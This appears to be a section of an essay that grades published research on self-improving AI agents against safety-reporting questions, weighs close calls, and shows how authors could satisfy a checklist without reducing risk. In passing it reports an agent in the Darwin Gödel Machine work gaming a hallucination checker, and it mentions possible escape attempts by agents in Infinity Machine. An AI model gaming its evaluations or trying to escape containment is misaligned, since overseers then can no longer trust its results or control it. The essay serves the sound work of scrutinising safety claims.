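Some of these verdicts are close. When Reed and colleagues applied STREAM, two of them scored every criterion separately for most tests and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies for comment. They still thought reasonable observers could disagree with some of their scores.

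The "no" for testing in the Darwin Gödel Machine column is one of the less certain ratings. Zhang and colleagues compared gaming with the hallucination checker hidden and visible, which could count as a partial test, but the comparison leaves out the sandbox, their main safeguard.

The same paper's "partly" for naming a route could be a "yes", because the time limit addresses a complete route to harm, in which a program that never stops could exhaust the machine's resources. But this hazard is minor compared with the vulnerabilities and misaligned behaviour that the paper discusses first, and the grade in the table is based on those.

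*Hyperagents* is hard to classify because it is unclear what counts as a failure. An appendix describes a paper-reviewing agent that accepted 99% of submissions and was right 49% of the time, about the same as chance. The system detected and corrected the imbalance, which raised accuracy to 63%. Zhang and colleagues present this correction as a useful skill that the system developed. A reader could fairly count the initial over-acceptance as a reported failure, since an automated reviewer that accepts nearly everything would do harm at a real conference. It earns no credit in the table because the agent had not gamed its score or amplified a human bias, the two dangers that the paper's safety appendix describes.

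Whether *Hyperagents* claims a safety gain is also debatable. It reports no measurement of one, but its conclusion says that the system "suggests a path toward safe self-accelerating systems", provided that people work out the safety considerations. A reader who takes this as a claim about safety rather than a hope would change the cell from "does not apply" to "no".

The "yes" for *Infinity Machine* under failures and search is doubtful, because nobody searched systematically for escape attempts. Ganesan admits this, which is enough if the criterion covers only reporting, and similar disclosure would earn credit under STREAM. A reader who requires the search itself would change the rating to "partly".

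*Infinity Machine* is level with or ahead of the other two papers in each of the first five rows, even if every close call goes against it and in their favour. The order of the other two depends on the reader, so two people who use the questions should compare their reasons before their grades.

Graders of company policies face similar choices. xAI planned to track how much of its code its own models wrote. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats this plan as a sign that xAI was aware of the risk from automated AI research, but not as a systematic way of managing it. Another grader might have given xAI more credit for choosing something it could measure.

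The questions also leave out some things that deserve credit. The table has no row for releasing logs, as the *Hyperagents* researchers did. It also has no row for avoiding a risk, which can protect people better than a safeguard would. In the ethics statement for the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, Zhang and colleagues say they did not deploy any of the agents in real development environments.

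The grades also don't rank the experiments by danger. An untested sandbox is a smaller problem for the Darwin Gödel Machine because it ran mainly on a much weaker model than the agents in *Infinity Machine* did.

### How to pass without making anything safer

Suppose the four university researchers build a new agent that finds security flaws in web servers and publish it for anyone to download. They know the six questions and write this safety section: "A faulty script could fill the shared disk and crash other users' programs. We therefore limited the agent's folder to 50 gigabytes. A script that tried to write 60 gigabytes stopped at the limit. We searched all our logs for disk errors and found two, both inside the folder. These results apply only to our server. We do not claim that the agent improves AI safety."

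This gets "yes" on five questions, and the sixth doesn't apply. Every sentence could be true, and the disk limit may even have been the server's default setting. But the section analyses a small risk properly while omitting the obvious larger one, that a stranger could use the agent to break into websites.

They could do much the same with the question about failures. To look candid, they can admit to something harmless, such as two disk errors, and readers may then trust them on everything else. In the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, Zhang and colleagues end their account of the agent that cheated by quoting Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law also applies to researchers who write a safety section to match a list of questions.

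Readers can protect themselves by writing down the worst plausible use or accident, based only on the title and abstract, before they open the safety section. If the section doesn't mention it, the other answers matter much less. This takes a few seconds for a paper about an agent that finds flaws in web servers, but it is harder in a field the reader doesn't know, where the worst outcome may depend on technical details that only the authors understand.

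Authors could help by answering a version of the tenth question on the x-risk sheet, where Hendrycks and Mazeika ask for a way the work could make things worse. Authors can still give weak answers, but readers would easily notice if a team that built a tool for finding security flaws mentioned only a trivial problem, such as its use of disk space.

A seventh question could ask whether a paper deals with the most serious route to harm. It would catch the disk-space trick, but fair readers would disagree about it more than about any other question. They can usually agree on whether a paper reports a test of its sandbox, but they may never agree on whether a self-improving coding agent's worst danger is a deleted folder, a flaw in published code or a much stronger successor.
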